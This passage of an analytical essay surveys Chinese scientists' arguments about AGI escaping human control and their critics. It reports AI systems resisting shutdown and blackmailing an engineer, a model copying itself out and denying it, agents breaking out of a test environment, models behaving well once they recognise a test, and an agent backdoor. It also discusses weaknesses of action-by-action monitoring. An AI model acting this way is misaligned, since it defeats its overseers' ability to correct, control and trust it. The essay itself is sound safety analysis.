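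The second source is unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket launch failed because a high-precision number was too long for the hardware, and a false assumption in trading software contributed to a "flash crash" on Wall Street. Ordinary engineering failures like these would do more damage if AGI ran much of the economy.

The third source, the "uncontrollability of autonomous consciousness" (自主意识的不可控性), is the only one that leads to AI escaping human control. People design the first version of the system and the rules by which it develops. The system then designs better rules for itself and improves faster with each round, until people can no longer understand it.

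Liu and colleagues take their account of what happens next from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because doing so suits it, and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Liu and colleagues leave out this strategic motive and say only that a weak AI is no cause for concern and that nobody can be sure a stronger, conscious one will keep obeying. But in another passage they compare people to an employer and AGI to an agent that can devise its own strategies, and they conclude, as Bostrom does, that good behaviour in early tests is no guide to how the system will behave later.

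Liu and colleagues propose countermeasures for both research and use. During research, they say, scientists should make models easier to interpret, set explicit rules for what a system may do, monitor its actions and interrupt any that break the rules, and standardise designs, training methods, data and safety measures. Before a system goes into use, its makers should choose its motives, and the paper discusses four methods for this from Bostrom's book.

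- **Direct specification** means writing down rules or goals. They doubt that anyone could get these right the first time. An AI told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.
- **Domestication** gives the AI modest ambitions, so that it keeps to a limited range of activity of its own accord.
- **Augmentation** starts with an agent that already has good motives and makes it more intelligent. The motives may not survive the change.
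- **Indirect specification** gives the AI a procedure for working out the right standards by itself.

The reasoning has several flaws. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises the passage on human values, in which the authors first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil them, then say that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely hard and would work only in a whole-brain simulation. The Chinese wording allows a more charitable reading, in which the second point applies only to copying human evolution and not to evolutionary algorithms in general. Even so, the authors never explain who would judge which values are good.

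A more serious problem is that the plan to monitor behaviour checks each action separately. Liu and colleagues propose this because they accept that nobody can inspect the reasoning of the part of the system that holds its values. Separate checks could work for a robot arm, but they would be much weaker against an AI that sends emails, since a series of individually harmless messages can add up to fraud. The checks would also have to constrain an AI that Liu and colleagues expect to be far more intelligent than the people who write the rules. Much of their section on standards is about making AI run faster. They recommend standard building blocks and training methods largely because chip designers could then accelerate them.

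The paper is more valuable as evidence of what senior scientists would endorse than as a plan. Eighteen months before ChatGPT's release, Huang and Gao endorsed the statement that the default result of an intelligence explosion is certain disaster. They also complained that Chinese academics and companies rarely paid attention to AGI safety.

### Huang Tiejun on sudden and gradual dangers

In later talks Huang has sorted risks by how quickly people notice them. The first atomic bomb was a sudden danger that the world understood at once. Chemical fertiliser was a gradual one, whose pollution was hard to measure but did significant harm. Huang also classes the mass of low-quality text from language models as a gradual danger.

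Loss of control could take either form. An AI that seized a power grid would resemble the bomb, while a society that gradually handed decisions to machines until it could no longer take them back would be closer to the fertiliser case. Testing a single model would not detect this second problem.

Huang also expresses less certainty than the 2021 paper that being overtaken would be a disaster. In his 2015 article he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would help them overcome their physical limits, though he admitted that it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet angels or devils. He has since described AGI's core mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines going into space while people look after the Earth. He asks what will be left for us to do in 2045. Someone with these views can accept the first and fourth steps of the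 argument without concluding that humanity will die out.

### Zhang Bo on control and intelligence

Zhang's claim that people have already lost control of crude machines requires only the wider sense of "loss of control" in the Tsinghua CISS glossary, in which a system fails to work as people intend. Such a system does not need superhuman ability or hidden goals. An image classifier is out of control in this sense if changing a few pixels can fool it, even though its owner can still switch it off.

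Zhang explains the problem by dividing the history of AI into three generations. The first consisted of expert systems, which were rigid and limited because they followed rules written by people. The second learns from data and is much more capable, but it is fragile, hard to explain and hard to control. He wants a third generation that combines the strengths of the other two by drawing on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

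Zhang believes that the third generation would solve the engineering problems, but also that intelligence and control conflict by nature. People who want machines to become intelligent, he says, "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'" and must allow them some freedom and initiative. On this view, a third-generation system could be more robust than today's systems but also harder to command.

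The two claims are compatible if "control" means predictability in one and obedience in the other. Better engineering could make a system predictable, but an intelligent assistant would still need the freedom to choose how to do its work. However, Zhang does not show that freedom over methods has to become freedom over goals. A taxi driver chooses the route but still takes passengers where they want to go. Zhang's warning about machines that surpass human intelligence depends on that step, so it is weaker than his complaint about existing systems.

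### Andrew Yao on deception

Yao's case centres on deception. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, reports that Yao spoke of "existential risks" (生存性风险) and cited a model that sent threatening internal emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

He was probably describing a test of Anthropic's Claude 4. Urbain (2025), in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, reported that the model had blackmailed an engineer over an extramarital affair when threatened with being unplugged. Fortune's Chinese edition published the story two days later as *在压力测试场景中,人工智能有可能会威胁其创造者*. The Chinese version also reported that OpenAI's o1 had tried to copy itself to outside servers and denied it when caught, and that such deception had so far appeared only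 when researchers deliberately set up extreme scenarios.

That qualification weakened Yao's example at the time. If a model blackmails someone in a story built to tempt it, this shows that it is capable of blackmail but is not evidence of a lasting drive to survive. The events of 2026 have made the qualification less reassuring. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill that was not designed to provoke disobedience. They were trying to finish a task rather than avoid being switched off, so the incident supports Yao's general worry better than it supports his example.

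There is also Chinese evidence that deception increases with ability. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that a team at Fudan University found more capable models were more likely to recognise a test and behave well because of it. If this pattern holds, tests become less informative as models become more dangerous, which is a stronger reason for concern than any single case of blackmail.

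Yao's most recent joint statement is about people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, held in London in April 2026, he and other scientists called on countries to cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited skills could acquire some of a state's hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

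### Zeng Yi on extinction

Zeng states the conclusion more bluntly than the others. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding them might take decades. On Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, he said there was still no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough.

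In an earlier interview, from May 2023, Zeng told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, that he had signed the open letter calling for a pause because large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become a 实存风险 within weeks. Here the term means an actual risk, as opposed to a potential one, though it is easily mistaken for 生存性风险, "existential risk". Zeng meant that harm could arrive quickly, not that humanity might be weeks from extinction.

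Zeng's best-known comparison, which he made in 2024, is that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. It explains how an AI could destroy humanity without hating it, just as builders who flatten an anthill have nothing against the ants. But ants did not design people or choose what people care about, whereas developers have at least some influence over an AI's goals. Zeng's answer, in effect, is that this influence will not last. In his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he raises the possibility that an AI able to evolve by itself will learn to use human limitations to reach its own goals. He also used the ants in a lecture at Peking University, described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, to introduce a criticism of people's habit of putting themselves at the centre of things.

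Developers now instil values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zeng expects this to fail with a superintelligence. In the China Daily interview, he proposes that the machine instead develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that it behaves well without rules imposed from outside. He doesn't explain how anyone would check that it had done so. If Yao is right about deception, a machine with no empathy could learn to appear empathetic.

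### Zhou Bowen's law and ladder

In December 2024 Zhou Bowen and three colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed the "AI-45° Law", which is more a plan than a warning. Their paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), describes a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally the two improve at the same rate, which produces a line at 45 degrees. They argue that in practice safety has fallen far behind, and they call the result "crippled AI". The area of high capability and low safety contains the red lines, such as autonomous replication, deception and help with weapons. The paper also places a "yellow line" before these, a set of warning thresholds beyond which a system needs stricter testing and safeguards.

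Zhou may have borrowed the graph from METR, an American group that tests AI models. He introduced it in a speech soon after METR published a similar one in an influential post. METR's version plotted dangerous capabilities against protective measures, a narrower and more practical comparison.

The law has two mathematical weaknesses. First, if capability and safety rise at the same rate, the gap between them never changes, so a developer whose safety work is behind today will stay equally far behind. It can reach the line only if its safety improves faster than its capability for a while. Second, neither quantity has a unit. Measuring capability on a different scale changes the angle, so nobody can say whether a given company is on the line. The yellow line is more useful because a regulator can set a threshold for one dangerous ability without measuring safety as a whole.

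To put the law into practice, Yang and colleagues propose the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". It adapts American computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks three kinds of question. The lowest rung is about which things occur together, the middle one about what happens if someone intervenes, and the top one about what would have happened if things had been different.

| Layer | Question | Main techniques |
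| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate alignment | What is it? | Training on good examples; machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | What will happen if someone intervenes on X? | Human feedback; controlled generation; study of a model's internal workings |
| Reflectable | What would have happened after a different choice? | Reflection on values; models of the world; counterfactual explanation |

Yang and colleagues also list five levels of trustworthiness, from lowest to highest: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Systems at higher levels rely more on the top layer. In late 2024 they placed models such as Llama and Qwen at the perception level. They placed OpenAI's o1 at the reasoning level, with a basic form of the reflectable layer, because it reviewed policies and checked for safety as it reasoned.

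Machine unlearning is a good test of the ladder. A simple way to get a model to forget how to make a nerve agent is to collect dangerous questions and answers and train the model to get worse at producing those answers. Yang and colleagues assign unlearning to the bottom layer because it works by fitting the model to data.

Unlearning is hard to place in one layer because it involves all three. Researchers at several Chinese institutions have proposed a method that locks the neurons tied to useful knowledge, then trains the rest of the model to give worse answers to harmful questions. According to the Concordia AI newsletter, they reported a three- to fourfold improvement in safety and a loss of about 0.15% in general usefulness. Acting on selected neurons is an intervention, which belongs in the middle layer. Another team, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University,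 found that many unlearning methods only suppress knowledge, which a little retraining brings back. To tell suppression from removal, they had to examine the model's internal representations, which is also middle-layer work. The goal of unlearning is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the dangerous material. This is a counterfactual, so it belongs in the top layer.

Other techniques are also hard to place. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that unlearning and human feedback are in different layers, although both often involve training the model further to avoid bad behaviour. An instruction to write in the style of Shakespeare counts as controlled generation, so an ordinary prompt ranks above retraining the model. Yang and colleagues cite the same study of self-consciousness in language models under both the middle and top layers.

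I think the trouble comes from a change in who does the reasoning. On the middle layer, researchers mostly intervene on the model, while on the top layer the model itself reflects on its choices and predicts their consequences. These abilities might make it safer, but they would also make it more capable. In July 2026 Zhou presented self-reflection as a route to greater intelligence, telling the WAIC science forum that models must learn to reflect on failure, recalibrate and update themselves to make scientific discoveries, according to Xie (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*. A developer who moves up the ladder may therefore move along both axes of Zhou's graph at once. A system that improves itself is also the third source of danger in the 2021 paper.

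The ladder works better as a list of research topics than as a sequence of steps that leads to safe AGI. Zhou's laboratory has tried to go further with SafeWork-R1, a model meant to show how to "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards, but the model's training is not obviously very different from the standard methods for reasoning models.

Zhou has since changed the metaphor. He now compares AI development to climbing a mountain, where every step up needs safe footing, and rejects the idea of a tug of war between development and safety, Fan and Jiang (2026) report in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*. He also separates the risks of AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks, from its risks as a "cognitive subject" (认知主体). He compared the second kind to a tiger cub that is adorable when small and may turn on people when it grows up.

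### What "consciousness" means in these texts

The Chinese word for "consciousness", 意识 (*yishi*), is also the everyday word for awareness in a much weaker sense, as in 安全意识, "safety awareness", which does not imply sensations. Foreign readers who see "consciousness" in a Chinese warning about AI may therefore take it as a claim about inner experience when it could mean only awareness. Some Chinese academics do use the word to include inner experience. *人工意识* (Lin 2025), a Peking University professor's introduction to artificial consciousness, defines 意识 as awareness together with subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon.

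One way to tell which sense of "consciousness" a writer needs is to replace the word with "goals of its own and the ability to plan" and see whether the argument still works. Zhang Bo's warning about "subjective consciousness" still works, as does most of the 2021 paper's third source of risk, since a system could redesign itself without feeling anything. But the same section of the paper also discusses whether the law should treat AGI as a conscious subject or as somebody's property, and that question depends on the stronger meaning. The paper also describes AGI as possibly a "machine with a soul".

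Liu and colleagues use the same Chinese term, 自主意识 ("autonomous consciousness"), for the danger and for something they hope AGI will produce through meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. They badly confuse the two, with no sign that the term has changed meaning, and this is hard to see in English translations.

Zeng Yi's usage is harder to restate without referring to consciousness. He describes superintelligence as a life-like entity with autonomous consciousness, treats that as a reason why people might not understand or control it, and hopes that a self-aware machine will develop empathy. A planning system with no inner life could also be beyond human understanding or control. Whether it could develop empathy depends on whether empathy requires feeling, which Zeng leaves open.

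Neither the Hugging Face agents nor the model in Yao's example had to be conscious to do what they did. But the loose vocabulary makes it easy for critics to argue, mistakenly, that machines cannot escape control because they are not conscious. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 described the danger more clearly. According to jacquesthibs's summary, it said that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion".

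## Objections to the warnings

Chinese critics of these warnings mainly argue that today's models are the wrong kind of machine to escape human control, that other harms are more urgent, that the people raising the alarm benefit from it, or that a bad comparison with nuclear weapons has distorted the discussion. These objections don't depend on showing that AI can never escape control. Some of the critics also give warnings of their own.

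### Language models are a dead end

Most of the recent alarm is about large language models, and much of it looks premature if they cannot lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun makes this case most bluntly, comparing China's achievements with such models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He says language models are impossible to interpret, may leak data, have no "cognitive architecture" and cannot reason causally or mathematically.

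*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, collects similar remarks by nine other senior Chinese scientists. Tang Jie thinks models must be "embodied in the world", able to sense and act in physical surroundings as a robot does. He expects larger models to keep improving but does not expect size alone to produce AGI. Huang Tiejun wants to combine language models, which learn from a fixed stock of data, with robots that learn by acting and with machines modelled on the brain. Zeng Yi is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in timed pulses like those in the brain. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complains that language models cannot recognise their own errors or identify the causes.

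Hannas and colleagues also looked for these doubts in research papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both AGI and language models. They found 35 papers through a database search and 43 more through a web search, then rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on obstacles to reaching AGI with language models.

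This method can show that prominent Chinese scientists have doubts, but not how common those doubts are, because the search did not count researchers who think the opposite. Zhu's name is on six of the 24 papers. Several others try to improve language models rather than replace them, so they are not evidence that researchers consider the models a dead end. One adapts the models to specialised fields, and another surveys how they learn from examples in a prompt.

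Tang hasn't given up on language models. According to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong when he spoke at a summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026. Executives at the summit said that chatbots were nearing their limits, as Du (2026) reported in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, but they wanted autonomous agents next. That makes the question of control more pressing, since agents broke into Hugging Face.

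Researchers can also doubt the prevailing route to AGI without doubting the danger. Zeng thinks only brain-like systems will lead to beneficial AI, and he also warns of human extinction. Zhu says people fear AI mainly because they distrust large models. He argues that trust requires shared values as well as competence, and that language models have no values. He wants a machine that can handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set its own tasks and act on values rather than data. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes his institute's design as a way to build agents with their own motivations.

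If Zhu is right about the route to AGI, the argument for worrying about control becomes stronger in one respect. The hardest step in the argument is explaining why a machine would have goals that its makers did not choose, and Zhu's machine would set some of its own goals by design. The machine's safety would then depend on whether its values were good and stayed good. The argument in the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues didn't rely on language models either, since they expected brain-like machines to be a route to AGI.

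Zhu's claim about mathematics is now out of date. Zeng and his co-authors wrote in *Building a Global AI Safety and Governance System for the Common Well-being of Humanity* (November 2025) that large models had reached or were close to expert-level reasoning in mathematics and programming, and models have improved at mathematics since then.

The other objections need different evidence. Mathematics suits these systems partly because a computer can check each step of a proof, and no comparable check exists for medical advice or a business plan. Zheng's point that a model may not detect its own errors could therefore hold even for a model that proves theorems. That is a reason for caution in using such systems, but it does not show that the danger is small.

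Chinese scientists also disagree about what larger models will be able to do. Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University, in a talk published as *Big Tech Can Scale, Others Should Focus on Vertical Applications*, says that new abilities tend to appear as models and their training data grow, and that nobody can predict when. Hannas and colleagues are sceptical and cite research that attributes many apparent jumps in ability to how researchers score tests. If Sun is right, the current limits of language models are weak evidence about what next year's models will be able to do.

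### Other risks are more urgent

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accepts that AI could escape human control but does not think governments should address this risk first. In a November 2025 report, it ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. *AI Safety in China* summarises the ranking.

| Priority | Risks | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Serious harms already visible in current systems | Severe and likely |
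| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Fairly mild, but likely, and the technology is mature |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, and the technology is immature |
| Low | Risks from uses still at the trial stage, or with limited reach | Little harm so far |

The argument, familiar from other kinds of regulation, is that officials have limited time and money, and companies are leaking data now. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Eric Xu makes the same argument more bluntly when he says that Chinese developers cannot yet feel the risks.

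The ranking puts data leaks above loss of control even though CAICT considers leaks much less severe. Likelihood and maturity together must therefore outweigh severity. But these two criteria largely measure how soon the harm could happen, so using both penalises a distant risk twice. Whether the order is sensible also depends on how much the two risks differ in likelihood and severity. If loss of control were a thousand times less likely than a leak but ten thousand times as harmful, its expected harm would still be ten times as great.

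The three criteria also leave out how long a remedy takes to prepare. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the central government suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree on the need for a comprehensive AI law, so the power could take years to establish. If the government waited until loss of control looked likely, it might not have the power in time.

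CAICT has itself published evidence that makes the danger look less remote. CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials in one experiment, and that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of the test that Yao seems to have had in mind. It also cites research on models that recognise when they are being tested. CAICT now lists alignment failures and "even loss of technical control" (甚至是技术失控) alongside ordinary security flaws, and says that developers cannot rely on fixing problems after they occur.

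This evidence does not require CAICT to change its ranking, since a model's refusal to shut down in a laboratory harms nobody. In the same governance report, CAICT describes a worldwide shift of attention from "macro" risks to problems that hold back the use of AI in industry, and its recommendations follow that shift. CAICT evidently knows the evidence on loss of control but gives it less weight than Zeng or Andrew Yao would.

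A more serious weakness is that CAICT groups loss of control with AGI and machine self-awareness. Its example of emerging self-awareness is AI agents conversing in a non-human language, but programs can exchange messages that people cannot read without being aware of anything, as networked computers do all the time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face eight months after the ranking didn't need to be self-aware or to count as AGI. CAICT may still be right that a superintelligence will not seize control soon, but agents that break out of a test environment are already a problem, and by CAICT's own criteria they belong near the top of the list.

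### The people who define the risk benefit from it

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), published in China Daily and on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports that scientists and policymakers from several countries nodded gravely in response. Dong had long wondered why such agreement never lasts beyond the conference. She argues that even if AI threatens everyone's survival, it does not bring countries together because they are competing over the definition of the risk itself.

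She contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation anyone can measure, and with climate change, for which scientists have agreed indicators. Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the worst danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else. States therefore choose definitions that suit them. The United States emphasises existential risk from frontier models, which makes its technology companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which extends its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, a description that challenges Western dominance.

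Dong finds the same pattern among companies and professions. OpenAI talks about alignment, where its research is strong, while economists warn about jobs and philosophers about moral hazards. She concludes that people now begin with a story about risk and work backwards to the technical threat. Whoever gets their definition of risk accepted as the scientific consensus gains influence over markets, standards and even the world order.

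Dong's account of the motives behind the warnings is plausible, but a self-serving warning can still be true. She partly grants this when she writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and she still wants technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards. Her argument is therefore a guide to international negotiations, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

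Dong's account fits the evidence only in part, and it describes some American companies better than the American government. Hinton has given almost the same speech since he left Google in 2023, so it is hard to see how his warning serves a company. Zeng and Yao also warn of existential risk, although Dong treats that as the American framing. The American government was hardly promoting that framing by the time she wrote. In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a review of earlier AI rules, as CAICT's governance report records, and the government later removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute.

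A defender of Dong could reply that Yao and Zeng gain prestige abroad by warning of extinction. Perhaps they do, but anyone determined to find an interest behind a statement will usually find one, including behind the opposite statement. Suspicion about motives therefore gives us no reason to believe one side over the other.

Zhu complains in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most company figures who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs who use the term to raise money. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview in which Zhu called the race a struggle to control the narrative. But his institute also has a commercial interest. In August 2025 it helped to launch a Shanghai incubator for companies that expect to succeed in a "post-language-model era", and Caixin reports that the incubator's community has more than 200 firms. These companies would benefit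 if investors came to see language models as a dead end. Readers therefore have a reason to check Zhu's criticisms, as they would check a warning from Anthropic, but the institute's interest doesn't refute them.

Dong's argument is more helpful for deciding which claims to check and how. Rivals can test for themselves whether a model refuses to shut down, whoever first reported it. Deciding what counts as an "unacceptable risk", another of her examples, involves a judgment about values and interests, so it matters much more who decides. The quarrel over Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026 mixed these two kinds of claim.

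### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (*跨越核技术类比陷阱*, 2025) that comparing AI with nuclear technology produces bad policy. Many people who want strict controls on AI make this comparison. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has used it to argue for limits on the open release of frontier models. In 2023 Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison urged governments to learn from nuclear arms control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

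Critics of the warnings use the term "disruptive-technology error" (颠覆性技术误区) for the mistake of grouping AI with nuclear weapons because each stands out from the other technologies of its time. Two things can be exceptional for different reasons, just as a giant and a dwarf are both of unusual height but need different clothes.

Su and Jia find large underlying differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments developed nuclear technology in secret laboratories for a limited set of uses. AI depends heavily on open research, and its developers often cannot predict how people will use it. With nuclear technology, regulators know what the danger is but may not know who has the material, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, they see "shared ignorance" (共同无知), because neither regulators nor developers know in advance what harm will occur or where. Denis Hayes, an American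 environmentalist, argued in the 1970s that nuclear power needs central control, while solar power suits looser organisation. Su and Jia borrow this comparison and place AI closer to solar power.

The comparison can also change what governments do, because people who see AI as a kind of weapon are more likely to treat open-weight models as a security threat and to restrict research that could improve them. Su and Jia also worry that governments will put so much money into AI that they miss the next important technology. Few people predicted AI's present importance before 2022, and Su and Jia doubt that anyone can predict what will come after it.

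The "Cold War error" (冷战误区) is to treat US-China relations like US-Soviet relations. The two Cold War blocs hardly traded with each other, whereas the Chinese and American economies are closely connected and many other countries influence how AI develops. Controls on uranium and plutonium worked fairly well because the materials were scarce and the facilities easy to monitor, but algorithms and data spread much more easily. Su and Jia cite a January 2025 American rule that would have cut China off from advanced chips, model weights and cloud computing. They expect such a blockade to speed up China's efforts to replace foreign technology, and point to DeepSeek's open models as evidence that a blockade cannot work.

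Some critics of the warnings also argue that talk of a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could encourage an AI race. That treaty limited what latecomers could do, so a country that expects similar limits on AI has a reason to develop as much as it can before they take effect.

This last point is one of their best, because it identifies how a warning could make the danger worse. They also observe that people use the nuclear comparison to argue against controls, on the grounds that a country must not lose the race. A Chinese example is Zhu's 2023 proposal that China treat AI with the same strategic urgency as a nuclear weapons programme.

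Su and Jia are less convincing on how easily AI spreads. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but training a new frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which governments can count and restrict more easily than algorithms. Later in the article, they concede that the rise of large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. The comparison with scarce nuclear material therefore fits the most powerful models better than they acknowledge in their main argument, though it becomes much weaker once a developer releases a model's weights.

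Their view that nobody knows what harms AI will cause is also hard to reconcile with their advice on reassuring the public. They believe the nuclear comparison has exaggerated the risk, and they want experts to calm people by using less frightening comparisons, such as electricity, the steam engine and even the sweetener aspartame, an ingredient in many products. But if the harms are unknown, nobody knows that the fears are exaggerated, and such ignorance could justify more caution as easily as less.

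Su and Jia criticise a way of thinking about remedies more than the warning itself. The nuclear comparison is not part of the four-step argument that AI could escape human control, so someone could agree with them about treaties, export controls and the Cold War and still accept everything Yao says about deception.

Other Chinese writers have changed the comparison instead of dropping it. *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (*从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 2025) uses a "Chernobyl accident" in AI as its central image and asks how safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems could prevent one. Its author, Weng Chunlu, is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. A reactor can explode without an enemy or an arms race, so his version avoids the Cold War error. It may still make AI accidents sound more predictable than they are, because engineers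 understood reactors far better than anyone understands a large model.

In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University begin with harms that people already experience. They say that existential risk ultimately depends on the arrival of AGI or superintelligence, which still faces serious obstacles. They trace most of the present risk to goal misalignment (目标偏差), in which a system pursues something other than what people want, and connect it with algorithmic bias and disruption to employment. They say the final outcome could be human extinction, including through changes in warfare and the environment.

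Explaining AI risk through familiar problems such as algorithmic bias has a practical advantage over the nuclear comparison. An official who has never thought about superintelligence has probably dealt with a biased algorithm, and can understand how a more powerful system with a badly chosen goal might do more damage. For example, a recruitment system that learns to copy a company's past decisions may reject good candidates because it has the wrong target.

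Yao and Zhang treat bias and job losses as early forms of existential risk, which makes the idea more familiar but less precise. Job losses are a poor example, because an AI system that replaces a translator may be doing what the employer wants. The harm comes from a conflict between people, which better alignment would not solve. A government could reduce bias and retrain every translator without learning how to stop a system that resists being switched off.

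Work at Fudan has since gone in different directions. A July 2026 report by Yao's team, published by the university, is mainly about the gap between rich and poor countries and how great-power competition divides AI governance. In the same month, another Fudan group wrote about superintelligence as a risk bound up with human existence and suggested ethical contracts between people and robots.

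## Which risks get most attention, and how widely they are feared

The prominence of Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and their critics does not show how many of their colleagues agree with them or work on the problems they describe. The available figures are Concordia AI's counts of research papers and a few opinion surveys. Paper counts measure what researchers work on, which may depend more on grants, regulation and ease of publication than on what they fear.

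### How Concordia AI counts papers

Concordia AI's database covers technical papers and preprints on frontier AI safety since April 2023 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. *The State of AI Safety in China* explains that a paper qualifies only if it studies a frontier model, usually a large general-purpose model or one built for scientific research. Staff then sort the papers by research direction.

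- **Alignment** has its broad sense here, which includes making AI's actions benefit society.
- **Robustness** is work on models' resistance to attacks and unusual inputs.
- **Systemic safety** covers wider problems such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and the misuse of AI in science.
- **Monitoring** includes tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

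Concordia AI identifies leading research groups by the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work. A group counts as "key" if at least one of these researchers has three papers in the database. Eleven groups met this standard in May 2024, compared with 13 on an earlier list that used a much lower one. Eight of the 11 had a senior researcher who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who ranked among the most cited 2% in their field. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that their safety work will be good, though it admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date.

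The rule selects papers by the model they study, regardless of how much harm they address. It includes a paper on a large language model in which researchers at Peking University and WeChat showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in an AI agent that shops online. It excludes studies of small image classifiers, although Zhang Bo thinks the fragility of such systems means that people have already lost control of them. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished work and papers in law, philosophy and international relations, where much of the debate takes place. According to Lee, for example, DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks without releasing the results.

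### From six papers a month to 57

The count has risen at every stage since 2023. The latest figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April to October 2023 | About 6 | 13, by a lower standard |
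| November 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| All of 2024 | 18 | 24 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 (July 2026) |

The monthly number of papers stayed steady throughout 2024, and Concordia AI thought at the end of that year that interest might have levelled off, but the number then doubled within months. However, the last two figures are for single months, and researchers often release papers in bursts around conference deadlines, so 57 may not be typical of 2026. The table also can't show whether safety is taking a larger share of Chinese AI research, because that would require a count of all Chinese papers on frontier models, which have presumably multiplied too.

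The number of key groups more than doubled in 2024 while the monthly output of papers held steady. Concordia AI suggests that more researchers were making safety their main subject. Part of the increase may also come from the counting rule. If Concordia AI counted papers from April 2023 both times, groups had seven more months to reach the threshold of three papers by the second count. Since then, researchers have published many more papers, but the number of key groups has grown by only four. Most of the growth in papers must have come from groups already on the list or from researchers who have not yet reached the threshold.

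Universities made up 20 of the 28 groups in the field in 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the largest single contributor that EconoTimes mentions, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Companies had a small part in 2024, but the number of private laboratories on the list rose from two to five that year.

### Alignment, robustness and the missing interpretability work

Alignment was the most popular research direction in spring 2024, and alignment and robustness still led at the end of the year. Alignment leads partly because it covers a wide range of work. Some of that work directly addresses the fear that people will be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, for instance, has studied how a weaker model might correct a stronger one. Other papers are closer to product design. A Tsinghua institute argued that an agent should be aligned with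 its user's intentions, its surroundings and its own limits of time and money, which would be useful in any office assistant.

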